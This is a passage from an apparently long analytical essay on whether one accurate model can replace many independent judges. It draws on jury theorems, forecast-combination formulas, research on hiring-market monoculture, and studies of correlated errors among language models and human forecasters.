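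Shared evidence also limits how accurate a jury can be. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) point out that jurors don't observe the crime, only the same body of evidence about it. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, adding jurors doesn't make that evidence less misleading. Dietrich and List assume that jurors interpret the evidence independently and that each is more likely than not to reach the ideal interpretation, the one a perfectly competent observer would give. They prove that as the jury grows, its majority almost certainly reaches the ideal interpretation, but its chance of being right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

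Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases and each juror interprets it ideally 75% of the time. A juror is then right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, since a juror who misreads misleading evidence reaches the truth by accident). If 101 such jurors erred independently, their majority would almost never be wrong. But because they share the same evidence, a jury of any size can be right at most 90% of the time. Suppose also that a court considers guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand and convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95%. Even a unanimous jury of ten million would then not justify a conviction.

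This ceiling greatly lowers the accuracy a model needs before other opinions add nothing. A model that always interprets the same evidence ideally is right 90% of the time, and the jurors can't improve on it, because their votes depend on the truth only through the evidence, and the model has already used everything relevant in that evidence. Someone who knew only the accuracies and assumed independence would wrongly conclude that three dissenting jurors should overturn the model, since its weight would be 2.197 and each juror's 0.847.

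Someone who brings new evidence may add more than someone who rereads the old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on one patient. If the tests err independently, adding more of them can bring the group as close to certainty as Condorcet's theorem predicts. According to the entry, the errors are probably never fully independent, because something in the patient's body may disturb every test. Still, a doctor with a new test may improve on a model that no number of doctors rereading the same scan could correct.

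*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) extends the argument from shared evidence to every common cause of error. Depending on the causes present, a problem can be easy, meaning each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, or difficult, meaning each is more likely to be wrong. As a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right about easy problems and wrong about difficult ones. If 80% of the problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the majority's accuracy approaches 80%.

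A large crowd can be less accurate than one of its members. In an example from the same paper, half the problems are easy and half are difficult. Each judge is right about 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the difficult ones, or 74% overall. A majority vote of a huge crowd gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right 50% of the time. Any model that is right more than half the time would be more accurate than that majority, though it might be much less accurate than a single judge.

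### When judges' errors are opposed

Correlation can also be negative, so that one judge's mistake makes another's less likely. Shapley and Grofman imagine three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong in any given case, though nobody knows which. The other two each have a high probability of being right. If that probability is 90%, each judge is right 60% of the time overall, and the majority is right 81% of the time, whenever both of the other two are right. If the three judges erred independently, their majority would be right 64.8% of the time, and if they were copies of one another, 60%. The accuracy a model needs to replace them therefore ranges from 60% to 81%, depending on how their errors are correlated, even though each judge is 60% accurate in all three cases.

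Shapley and Grofman suggest a practical approximation for groups in which some judges are similar. The method is to divide the judges into blocs whose members err together, with the blocs roughly independent of each other, then find the best rule within each bloc and weight each bloc as a single judge. If the twelve 60% judges who could overturn the 99% model were four groups of three identical judges, their total weight would be 1.622 instead of 4.866, far too little to overturn the model.

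### When a less accurate crowd improves a better model

Suppose now that a model estimates the same quantity as a crowd and is more accurate than the crowd's average. Should anyone still mix the two estimates? Bates and Granger worked out the mathematics in 1969, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, set it out for two forecasts that are each right on average. Let σₘ be the model's standard error, σ_c the crowd's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If the crowd receives a share *w* of the weight and the model the rest, the variance of the mixture is

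(1 − w)²σₘ² + w²σ_c² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₘσ_c.

With *w* at zero, this is just the model's own variance. Raising *w* slightly changes it at a rate of 2ρσₘσ_c − 2σₘ², which is negative only if

ρ < σₘ / σ_c.

Averaging the crowd in helps only when the correlation is below this ratio.

The condition concerns how much of the model's error the crowd tends to share. When the model's estimate is too high by one unit, the best linear guess is that the crowd's is too high by ρσ_c/σₘ units. If that number is below 1, the crowd tends to be closer to the truth where the model is wrong, so moving some way towards the crowd reduces the model's errors. Moving towards the crowd makes the estimate worse if the number is above 1, because the crowd then tends to make the same errors on a larger scale.

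The share that minimises the variance is

w* = (σₘ² − ρσₘσ_c) / (σₘ² + σ_c² − 2ρσₘσ_c).

The average of the very large crowd described earlier has a standard error of 0.447. If its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the model's, the results differ sharply between a model with a standard error of 0.3 and one with a standard error of 0.1.

| | Model error 0.3 | Model error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation at which the crowd helps | 0.67 | 0.22 |
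| Best share for the crowd | 23.8% | −1.9% |
| Variance of the model alone | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Variance of the best mixture | 0.0782 | 0.0099 |
| Variance with 10% for the crowd | 0.0821 | 0.0125 |
| Variance with 50% for the crowd | 0.0926 | 0.0592 |

The crowd's variance is 0.2, more than twice that of the weaker model, yet the best mixture of the two has a variance 13% lower than the model's. If the crowd gets more than about 47% of the weight, the mixture is worse than the model alone, so a simple average would be slightly worse. For the more accurate model, a correlation of 0.3 is too high for adding the crowd to help. Giving the crowd even a tenth of the weight increases the variance by 25%.

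The negative share in the last column means that the best mixture lies beyond the model's estimate, on the side away from the crowd's. If both estimates tend to err in the same direction, and the crowd's tends to err further, the gap between them shows which way to correct the model. The crowd therefore still provides information, but in this case even the best correction would reduce the variance by only 0.6%. Radchenko and colleagues also show that negative weights are unstable, since small errors in estimating the variances and the correlation can change them greatly. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which often works better than using the estimated values. Radchenko and colleagues found that other cut-offs could work better still when combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

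The crowd adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio. Radchenko and colleagues mention a case of this, in which one forecast is the other plus unrelated noise. People who start from the model's estimate and adjust it at random would form such a crowd. However many of them reported, the model's estimate would still be the best one.

### How correlation changes the threshold

For this crowd, the condition sets a threshold for the model's standard error, below which averaging in the crowd's estimates no longer helps.

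| Correlation between the model's errors and the crowd's | Model's standard error at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0.224 |
| 0.8 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 0.447 |

If the model's errors correlate perfectly with the crowd's, the crowd adds nothing once the model matches its accuracy. If the errors are uncorrelated, the crowd can improve any imperfect model's estimate, because giving the crowd's estimate a small weight always removes a little error. In the yes-or-no decisions above, by contrast, eleven independent judges added nothing to a 99% accurate model. A weak opinion can shift an estimate slightly but may not be enough to change a verdict. In both settings, whether other judges add anything depends on both the model's accuracy and the correlation between its errors and theirs.

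A model's correlation with the crowd can also change as the model improves. Suppose the developers of the model with a standard error of 0.3 remove only mistakes unrelated to the crowd's. The errors it shares with the crowd then make up a growing part of what remains, so the correlation rises, and the crowd stops helping when the model's standard error falls to 0.20, well before it reaches the 0.134 in the table. If they remove shared mistakes instead, the correlation falls and the crowd remains useful for longer. The crowd could therefore help one model but not another that is equally accurate.

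In practice, nobody knows these quantities exactly. Forecasters have long observed that theoretically optimal weights often do worse on new data than a plain average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) offers a correction that makes such weights competitive again. A plain average is a reasonable fallback when the forecasters are about equally good, but not when a model is far better than the crowd (see the table of mixtures). In that case, a crowd that would help only very slightly in theory may not be worth including, because an error in its weight could reduce accuracy by more than the crowd improves it.

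The correlation also becomes harder to estimate as models get better. In a test of 1,000 cases, a model that is right 99% of the time makes about ten mistakes, which is too few to estimate precisely how often other judges would make the same ones.

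## Does the advantage of independent firms survive competition and pooling?

With two competing firms, independent judges improved the total value of hires only slightly. The improvement can grow as more firms compete, and under some conditions a large market of error-prone firms hires almost as well as if every firm knew each applicant's true value.

### A market with many firms

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market with many firms of equal size and fewer jobs than applicants. An applicant has the same true value *v* to every firm, but firm *f* sees only an estimate, *v* + *X*_f, where *X*_f is a random error. In a polyculture, each firm makes its own independent error about each applicant, while in a monoculture all firms see the same estimate, *v* + *X*. Applicants have random preferences among the firms and prefer any job to none.

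Hiring ends in a stable matching, meaning that no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In this model's stable matching, all firms have the same cutoff *P*, and each applicant takes the job they like best among the firms whose estimate of them is above *P*. *P* is the value at which the firms exactly fill their jobs.

In a monoculture, an applicant therefore gets a job if *v* + *X* is above the cutoff. In a polyculture with *m* firms, the condition is

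*v* + max(*X*₁, …, *X*_m) > *P*.

An applicant needs only one high estimate to be hired. Applicants in a polyculture have more chances to get one, so the cutoff has to be higher to keep the number of people hired the same.

Suppose firms estimate applicants' value independently, and Alice is worth slightly more than Bob. Bob can get a job while Alice gets none only if his highest estimate from any firm is above hers. The highest of a few errors is unpredictable, but for many kinds of error the highest of a thousand is almost the same for every applicant, so Alice comes out ahead. Peng and Garg prove that, for such errors, as the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 1 for applicants good enough to deserve one of the available jobs and 0 for everyone else. In a monoculture, adding firms changes nothing, and the shared model's errors always keep some of the best applicants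 out.

In one case that Peng and Garg simulate, applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. The best possible hires would have an average value of 0.75, and hires chosen by lottery would average 0.5. The figures below follow from their formulas but don't appear in the paper.

| Firms, each with its own judge | Average value of the people hired | Largest error a shared model can make and still match them | Hired applicants who get their first choice |
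|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.40 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.24 | 44% |
| 25 | 0.749 | 0.064 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.7499 | 0.017 | 26% |

The shared model's errors must be about an eighth the size of a single judge's to match 25 independent firms, and about a thirtieth to match 100. Any imperfect model does worse than independent firms once there are enough of them, but the gap may be small. A shared model whose largest error is 0.1 hires people worth 0.747 on average, so even an unlimited number of independent firms would improve on it by less than half a percent.

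### When more firms make hiring worse

The theorem requires the highest of *n* errors to get closer to its expected value as *n* grows. Errors with a fixed maximum and Gaussian errors both satisfy this condition. Roughly, very large overestimates must be rarer than under an exponential distribution, where the probability falls by a constant factor with each additional unit of error.

The reason is easiest to see at a single firm with two applicants whose true values differ by 1. The better applicant is more likely to pass the firm's cutoff by some ratio. The cutoff rises as the number of firms grows, so we need to know how this ratio changes at higher cutoffs.

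| Kind of error | Cutoff 2 above the weaker applicant's value | Cutoff 4 above it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 times | 43 times |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Heavy-tailed, with a 1/*x* chance of an error above *x* | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |

A higher cutoff separates the two applicants more sharply if errors are Gaussian, but hardly at all if they are heavy-tailed. This is because, with heavy-tailed errors, most of those who pass are people the firm has greatly overestimated, which can happen to any applicant.

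Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that the earlier result reverses when the errors in firms' estimates have heavy tails. As the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of getting a job approaches the same number, whatever their value, so hiring across the market approaches random selection even though each firm's estimates contain information. With exponential errors, an intermediate case, adding firms made little difference to who got a job in a simulation. These results hold whatever the applicants' preferences, and for firms of different sizes as long as none is disproportionately large.

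Peng and Garg compare the market to a teacher who judges students by their best test result instead of their average. If tests occasionally produce absurdly high marks, a student's best mark becomes less informative as the student takes more tests.

Heavy tails therefore lower the accuracy threshold. In a large enough market, a shared model need only be better than a lottery, and one no more accurate than each firm's own judge is enough. To tell which case applies, one would have to know how often the judges mistake a poor applicant for an outstanding one, not just how accurate they are on average.

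### What applicants gain from a shared model

In a monoculture, anyone who passes the cutoff passes it at every firm, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. In a polyculture, many people pass only at firms they like less. With 25 independent firms in the example above, only 29% of those hired get their first choice. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) also finds that correlation favours efficiency, but that inequality can arise when the rankings of one group are more correlated than those of another.

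Applicants don't all benefit equally. In the example, an applicant better than 90% of the others has a 90% chance of getting a job in a monoculture and is almost certain to get one with 25 independent firms. An applicant better than only 30% has a 30% chance in the monoculture and no chance with the 25 firms. For strong applicants, the monoculture offers a better chance of their favourite job but a higher risk of getting none.

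Applying widely also helps people in a polyculture, where each application is another chance of a high estimate, but it makes no difference in a monoculture. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions, where applicants who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Such differences in how widely people apply make a polyculture less accurate too, because a strong applicant who applies to few places may never receive a high enough estimate.

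### Errors that the judges share

Hedden and Raghavan give three reasons to doubt that independent firms would keep their advantage in practice: real judges make correlated errors, firms will look for new information when it pays, and a single model can combine many judgments.

Correlation matters because competition removes only the errors that differ between firms. Suppose each firm's estimate is *v* + *C* + *X*_f, where *C* is an error about the applicant that all firms share and *X*_f is the firm's own error. Peng and Garg's theorem then applies to *v* + *C* as if it were the true value. As the number of firms grows, they hire the people with the highest *v* + *C*, and adding more firms can't separate *v* from *C*. If *C* is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 in the example, the average value of the people hired can't rise above 0.737. A shared model with errors of the same size would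 do as well as any number of such firms, so the threshold no longer approaches perfection.

Peng and Garg tested their predictions with models trained on census data to predict whether a person's income exceeded a certain level, each using a different pair of personal characteristics. They drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy and compared a market in which five firms used different models with five markets in which all the firms used the same one. With data from Texas, hiring was more accurate in the mixed market than in any of the single-model markets for 47 of the 50 sets. With data from California, this was true for only 19 sets, though the mixed market beat the average of the five in 44. Firms in California would therefore often have done as well by all using the best of the five models. Peng and Garg suggest that the models' errors in the California data may not have had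 light enough tails.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 20 language models rated real résumés against job descriptions. The researchers simulated 1,500 hiring markets and compared the results with ratings by people. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used one model picked at random and best when each used one of the latest models from five companies, although those five made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. Greater accuracy thus outweighed some loss of diversity. But the study had no market in which every firm used the most accurate model, so it doesn't show that one model could have replaced the five. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

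Evidence on conventional hiring suggests that employers may be more independent than Hedden and Raghavan suppose. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. If most of the firms had shared a strong prejudice, more applicants would probably have been rejected everywhere. But the comparison concerns rejections rather than errors, so it is only indirect evidence about *C*.

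### Whether firms will look for their own information

Peng and Garg compare markets in which all firms share a model with markets in which none do. Hedden and Raghavan object that real firms can choose whether to share one. If all its rivals rely on the same model, a firm can profit by finding good people that model has overlooked.

A calculation for the 25-firm example supports them. Suppose 24 firms share a model whose errors reach 0.5, and one firm keeps its own judge, who is no more accurate than the model. That firm's hires are worth about 0.80 on average and the others' about 0.67, because it can hire good applicants whom the other firms all rejected. If judges cost nothing, such a monoculture wouldn't last.

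As the shared model improves, however, this incentive disappears long before independent judges stop being useful. Once the model's largest error falls below about 0.35, a single firm that returns to its own judge hires worse people than it did with the model, so each firm has reason to keep the model. But until that error falls to 0.064, all 25 firms would do better if they returned to their judges together. This is the same problem as in the two-firm theorem, over a much wider range of accuracy, though the loss is at most about 5%. The range would be narrower if a firm could combine the model's estimate with its judge's.

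Hedden and Raghavan rely on Kleinberg and colleagues for a general limit on such losses. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the two-firm model to any number of firms and rankings, some shared and others private. They show that when each firm chooses for itself, the total is at least half the best that the firms could achieve together. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of that best total to the worst total that can result when each firm chooses for itself, is therefore at most 2.

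The proof shows that the total value of the people hired in an equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its ranking alone, is at least half the total in the best arrangement. It divides the people hired in the best arrangement into two groups, based on whether another firm would already have taken them in the equilibrium before the turn of the firm that hires them in the best arrangement. If the people already taken account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half too, since it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half of the best total. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good as the person still available to it. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

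The last step requires rankings to put the better of any two candidates ahead at least as often as the worse one, wherever the other candidates are ranked. Gaussian errors and the Mallows model satisfy this condition, but a biased ranking may not. If a ranking can put the worse of two candidates ahead twice as often as the better one, the guarantee falls from half of the best total to a fifth. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

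Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the bound of 2 can't be improved. In their example, two candidates are valuable and a huge number are worthless. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. Another always puts both valuable candidates among the first *n* names, where *n* is the number of firms. If all firms use the second ranking, they hire both. But each firm prefers the first ranking, which guarantees the best candidate to whoever goes first, so in equilibrium the firms hire only one of the two. The better arrangement in this worst case is also a monoculture, so the loss comes from sharing the wrong ranking rather than from giving up independent judges.

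A guarantee of half the best total is also weak. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a lottery would achieve two thirds of the best total, so even a market that hired at random would meet the guarantee. Losses may usually be much smaller, as Hedden and Raghavan expect, but the bound doesn't establish that. The bound also measures losses against the best total that firms could achieve with the available rankings. If every employer dismissed its judges and only one vendor remained, the market would automatically achieve that total, however many good candidates the vendor missed. The bound applies to firms that hire in turn, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be in Peng and Garg's market.

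### Crowding around the same applicants

All these models assume that firms fill their jobs. In practice, a firm can interview only a limited number of people, and firms that use the same scoring model may all interview the same applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that see the same score for each applicant, equal to the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Each firm can interview a fixed share of the applicants and makes an offer to everyone who passes.

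Suppose two firms can each interview a fifth of the applicants, and each applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an applicant who passes one interview would also pass the other, and both firms interview everyone with a score above 0.8, then 18% of all applicants get jobs. If the firms instead divide up everyone with a score above 0.6, interviewing each person once, 32% get jobs. Neither firm then gains by changing its choices, because interviewing someone the other firm is also interviewing yields at most 0.5 expected hires, while interviewing one of its own applicants yields at least 0.6.

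With *N* firms that can each interview very few people, spreading out in this way multiplies the number of hires by almost *N*. The firms don't need a central planner, because in all of the researchers' numerical tests a planner would have achieved less than 15% more hires than firms acting in their own interest. A firm's best choice can be to interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth but skip the second.

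But to choose well, a firm must know how many others are interviewing the same applicant, and it can't easily learn this from experience. Suppose applicants in one group have a 10% chance of leading to a successful hire, and those in another have a 15% chance. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm would need 80 interviews in each group to tell the two apart correctly 80% of the time, and 254 to do so 95% of the time. They conclude that the hiring platform would have to disclose how much competition there is for each applicant.

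A simulated freight market supports the same conclusion. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier, the most common first choice among agents from each of the three AI companies tested. Mixing agents from different companies had no clear effect on this concentration. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus.

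Both studies suggest that some of the harm attributed to monoculture comes from firms crowding around the same applicants, which better information can reduce even if every firm keeps using the same model. But spreading out interviews doesn't correct the scores. An excellent applicant with a score near zero still gets no interview from any firm unless the applicant is judged differently.

### Combining the judges in one model

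Instead of each using its own estimate of an applicant, firms could all buy a score from a vendor that combines those estimates. In Peng and Garg's market, if that score were the highest of an applicant's separate estimates, firms would hire exactly the same people as in the polyculture, where the highest estimate already determines who gets a job. Everyone hired would also get their first-choice firm, because all firms would use the same score.

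Other ways of combining estimates can do better still. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets of 1,000 candidates whose values had a standard deviation of 1, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.5. In one version, firms took turns to hire one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and hiring ended in a stable matching. In the ordinary monoculture, firms shared one estimate of each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, and in the ensemble monoculture, all firms shared the average of the polyculture's estimates. Over 1,000 runs, the ensemble hired the best people for every number of firms tested. The polyculture was a close second, and the ordinary monoculture was a more distant third.

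The ensemble won because it used more information in each decision. With 25 firms, the average of their estimates has an error of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary monoculture's single estimate. The simulation therefore shows the value of pooling 25 judgments, and a model that makes only one judgment has that advantage only if its error is as low as 0.1.

The best method of pooling depends on the kind of error. In the example with evenly spread errors, a plain average of 25 estimates leads to hires worth 0.747, slightly less than the polyculture's 0.749. Averaging only the highest and lowest estimates gives 0.7493, slightly more. When errors are heavy-tailed, independent firms do very badly because the market relies on the highest estimate. An average can still work well if the errors aren't too extreme, so an ensemble can help most in this case.

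But all these ensembles need the separate judgments as inputs. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. They also describe two algorithms that both read applicants' CVs, where one adds a personality test and the other adds a search of social media. Each addition may be only slightly useful once the other is there, so a central designer may not think it worth including both. They answer that competition should supply the missing information, because a firm that finds it can hire people its rivals overlook.

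This answer is hard to combine with pooling. A firm profits from a new source of information because its rivals don't have it. If the firm's judgment goes into an ensemble that everyone uses, its rivals benefit just as much. If one of the 25 firms in the Gaussian example stops paying its judge, the ensemble's error rises from 0.100 to 0.102. All the firms share this small loss, but the firm that stopped paying keeps the whole saving. If every firm reasons this way, the ensemble gradually loses its judges and becomes an ordinary monoculture. A vendor could prevent this by paying for the judgments or by building many models itself, but models that learn from the same data may repeat each other's errors.

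An ensemble therefore still depends on diversity. Firms no longer need to make different decisions, but the vendor still has to combine judgments that have different errors. A single model could replace those judgments only if it were as accurate as the whole ensemble. With 25 independent judges, its error would have to be one fifth the size of each judge's.

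## Do other models and people still add information to the best model?

A firm that wants judgments with different errors can easily ask models from several companies the same question. It can also ask people, which takes longer and costs more. The other answers can correct the best model only where it is wrong and they are right.

### How alike the errors of different models are

Kim and colleagues compared models' mistakes on multiple-choice exam questions. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. They also used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. On HELM, the models matched 60% of the time. Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so wrong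 answers picked at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for wrong answers picked at random.

In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of HELM, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. A firm that buys from two leading companies in the hope of getting different errors may therefore gain little.

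But these percentages leave out every question that only one of the two models missed, so they don't show how often one could have corrected the other. Whether two models give the same wrong answer matters mainly when there are many models, because a right answer chosen by only a minority can still win a vote if the wrong answers are split among several options.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a score that covers all the questions:

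κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, and the second model correctly answers 45% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 90% if they were independent.

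Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. On two collections of difficult questions, κ rose with accuracy. A more accurate second model can therefore be less useful if it is also more similar to the first. For illustration, if two models are each right 70% of the time and κ is 0.2, the second correctly answers about 56% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 45% for the two models with 90% accuracy and a κ of 0.5.

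*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on forecasts instead of exam answers. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual correlation between members of a human crowd at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some random noise.

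The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, because part of the correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of questions, half of which turn out to be yes. Each forecasts 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are far too low when the answer is yes and far too high when it is no. People who answered the same questions would show some of this effect too, but Spiro takes the human figures from earlier research.

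Averaging models' forecasts can improve on the best model even when their errors have a correlation of 0.77. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better. Claude scored 0.161, and the other two models scored 0.183 and 0.182. A plain average of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150, based on Spiro's figures for each model's bias and each pair's correlation. Adding two less accurate models with very similar errors would therefore have improved on Claude's score by about 7%.

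All three models are long out of date, and they forecast using only each question's title and description. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084, far better than any of the models or their average.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. Within each kind, the models err independently. Each is right 75% of the time overall, so an analyst who ignores difficulty will expect them to agree on 62.5% of the questions. They actually agree on 70.5%, so the analyst will report excess agreement that disappears once difficulty is taken into account.

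Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this choice of baseline can change the result. They reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they accounted for question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

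The method has a weakness because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness on certain questions, those questions will look hard in general. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with programs that predict people's incomes from census data. When they analysed 40 random forests on their own, the forests' errors seemed unrelated. The similarity appeared only when they added other kinds of program, which got some of the cases the forests had missed right and so showed that those cases were hard for random forests in particular.

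Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that they can't tell from the HELM data whether its models are independent or so alike that the method can't detect their dependence. On Hugging Face, models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than the subjects they were good at, so they conclude that some monoculture exists there. Goel and colleagues had already found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and they doubt that difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy.

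For someone deciding whether to consult a second model, how much the models agree matters more than why. In the example with easy and hard questions, the second model is right on about 59% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 75% if all their errors were independent. These figures are the same whether the agreement comes from the models or the questions. The cause matters more when choosing what to do about the agreement, because a person or a different kind of program might help with questions that are hard only for language models, but no other judge is likely to help with questions that are hard for everyone.

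The evidence on hiring has the same problem, because applicants differ in suitability just as questions differ in difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the pymetrics applicants who applied for four positions received a negative recommendation for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have. One likely reason is that the vendor kept the results of an applicant's games for 330 days, so several models judged the same person on the same measurements. But some applicants may also have been weaker candidates for most jobs.

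This also complicates the comparison with the 108 large firms whose rejections looked independent. Researchers invented the applicants to those firms and deliberately made their résumés equally appealing, so firms deciding independently had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, so some would be rejected everywhere even if no two employers used the same vendor. The contrast between the two sets of data may therefore overstate the effect of sharing a vendor.

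Other evidence suggests that models are similar but far from identical. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all failed the same person, and changing the prompt produced some variety even with a single model. In Bommasani and colleagues' simulation, even the applicant with the fewest recommendations received one from 52 of the 495 models.

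### What other models add to the best one

The most direct test is whether a mixture of models does better than its best member. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, ran this test for the forecasting company Mantic on 113 Metaculus questions. They used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained further on forecasting. On their scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

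Mixing GPT-5's forecasts with Gemini 3 Pro's gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts were very similar. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts and measured how much the score would fall if one of the models were unavailable.

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without it |
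|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | 2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy but was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could replace each other.

The method behind these results somewhat favours mixtures. The rules for the five-forecast team allowed at most three forecasts from one model, so a single model could not have won. A single model could have won the tests with three models, and a mixture still came first. But Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mixtures on the same 113 questions used to score them, so the gains would probably be smaller on new questions. They give no margins of error and treat the order of the models as more reliable than the exact numbers.

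Adding forecasters without regard to their accuracy can make a team much less accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus tournament between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. The larger team's errors may well have been more varied, but not enough to make up for its less accurate members.

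The best forecasting model is often already an ensemble. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the leading system on its ForecastBench leaderboard came from Cassi AI. That system collects forecasts from several models, and another model then weighs their reasoning and gives a final answer. Even a monoculture built on this system would therefore draw on several models.

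### How people compare with the best models

When Spiro's three models were current, people could clearly improve on them. The gap has since closed on ordinary forecasting questions. The bot team in Metaculus's tournaments trailed the Pros by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily explain the last difference. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

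The Forecasting Research Institute also found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the study compares improving AI systems with old human forecasts. The institute also lists this as a limitation. The objection applies less to Metaculus's tournament, in which the Pros competed against the bots in the same season.

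Averaging two equally accurate forecasts helps unless their errors are perfectly correlated, so neither is redundant. At Spiro's correlation of 0.77, the average has a squared error about 11% lower than either forecast. At 0.95, the reduction is 2.5%. Some individual people also still outperformed all the bots in the summer tournament. Four of the ten Pros did so, though Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

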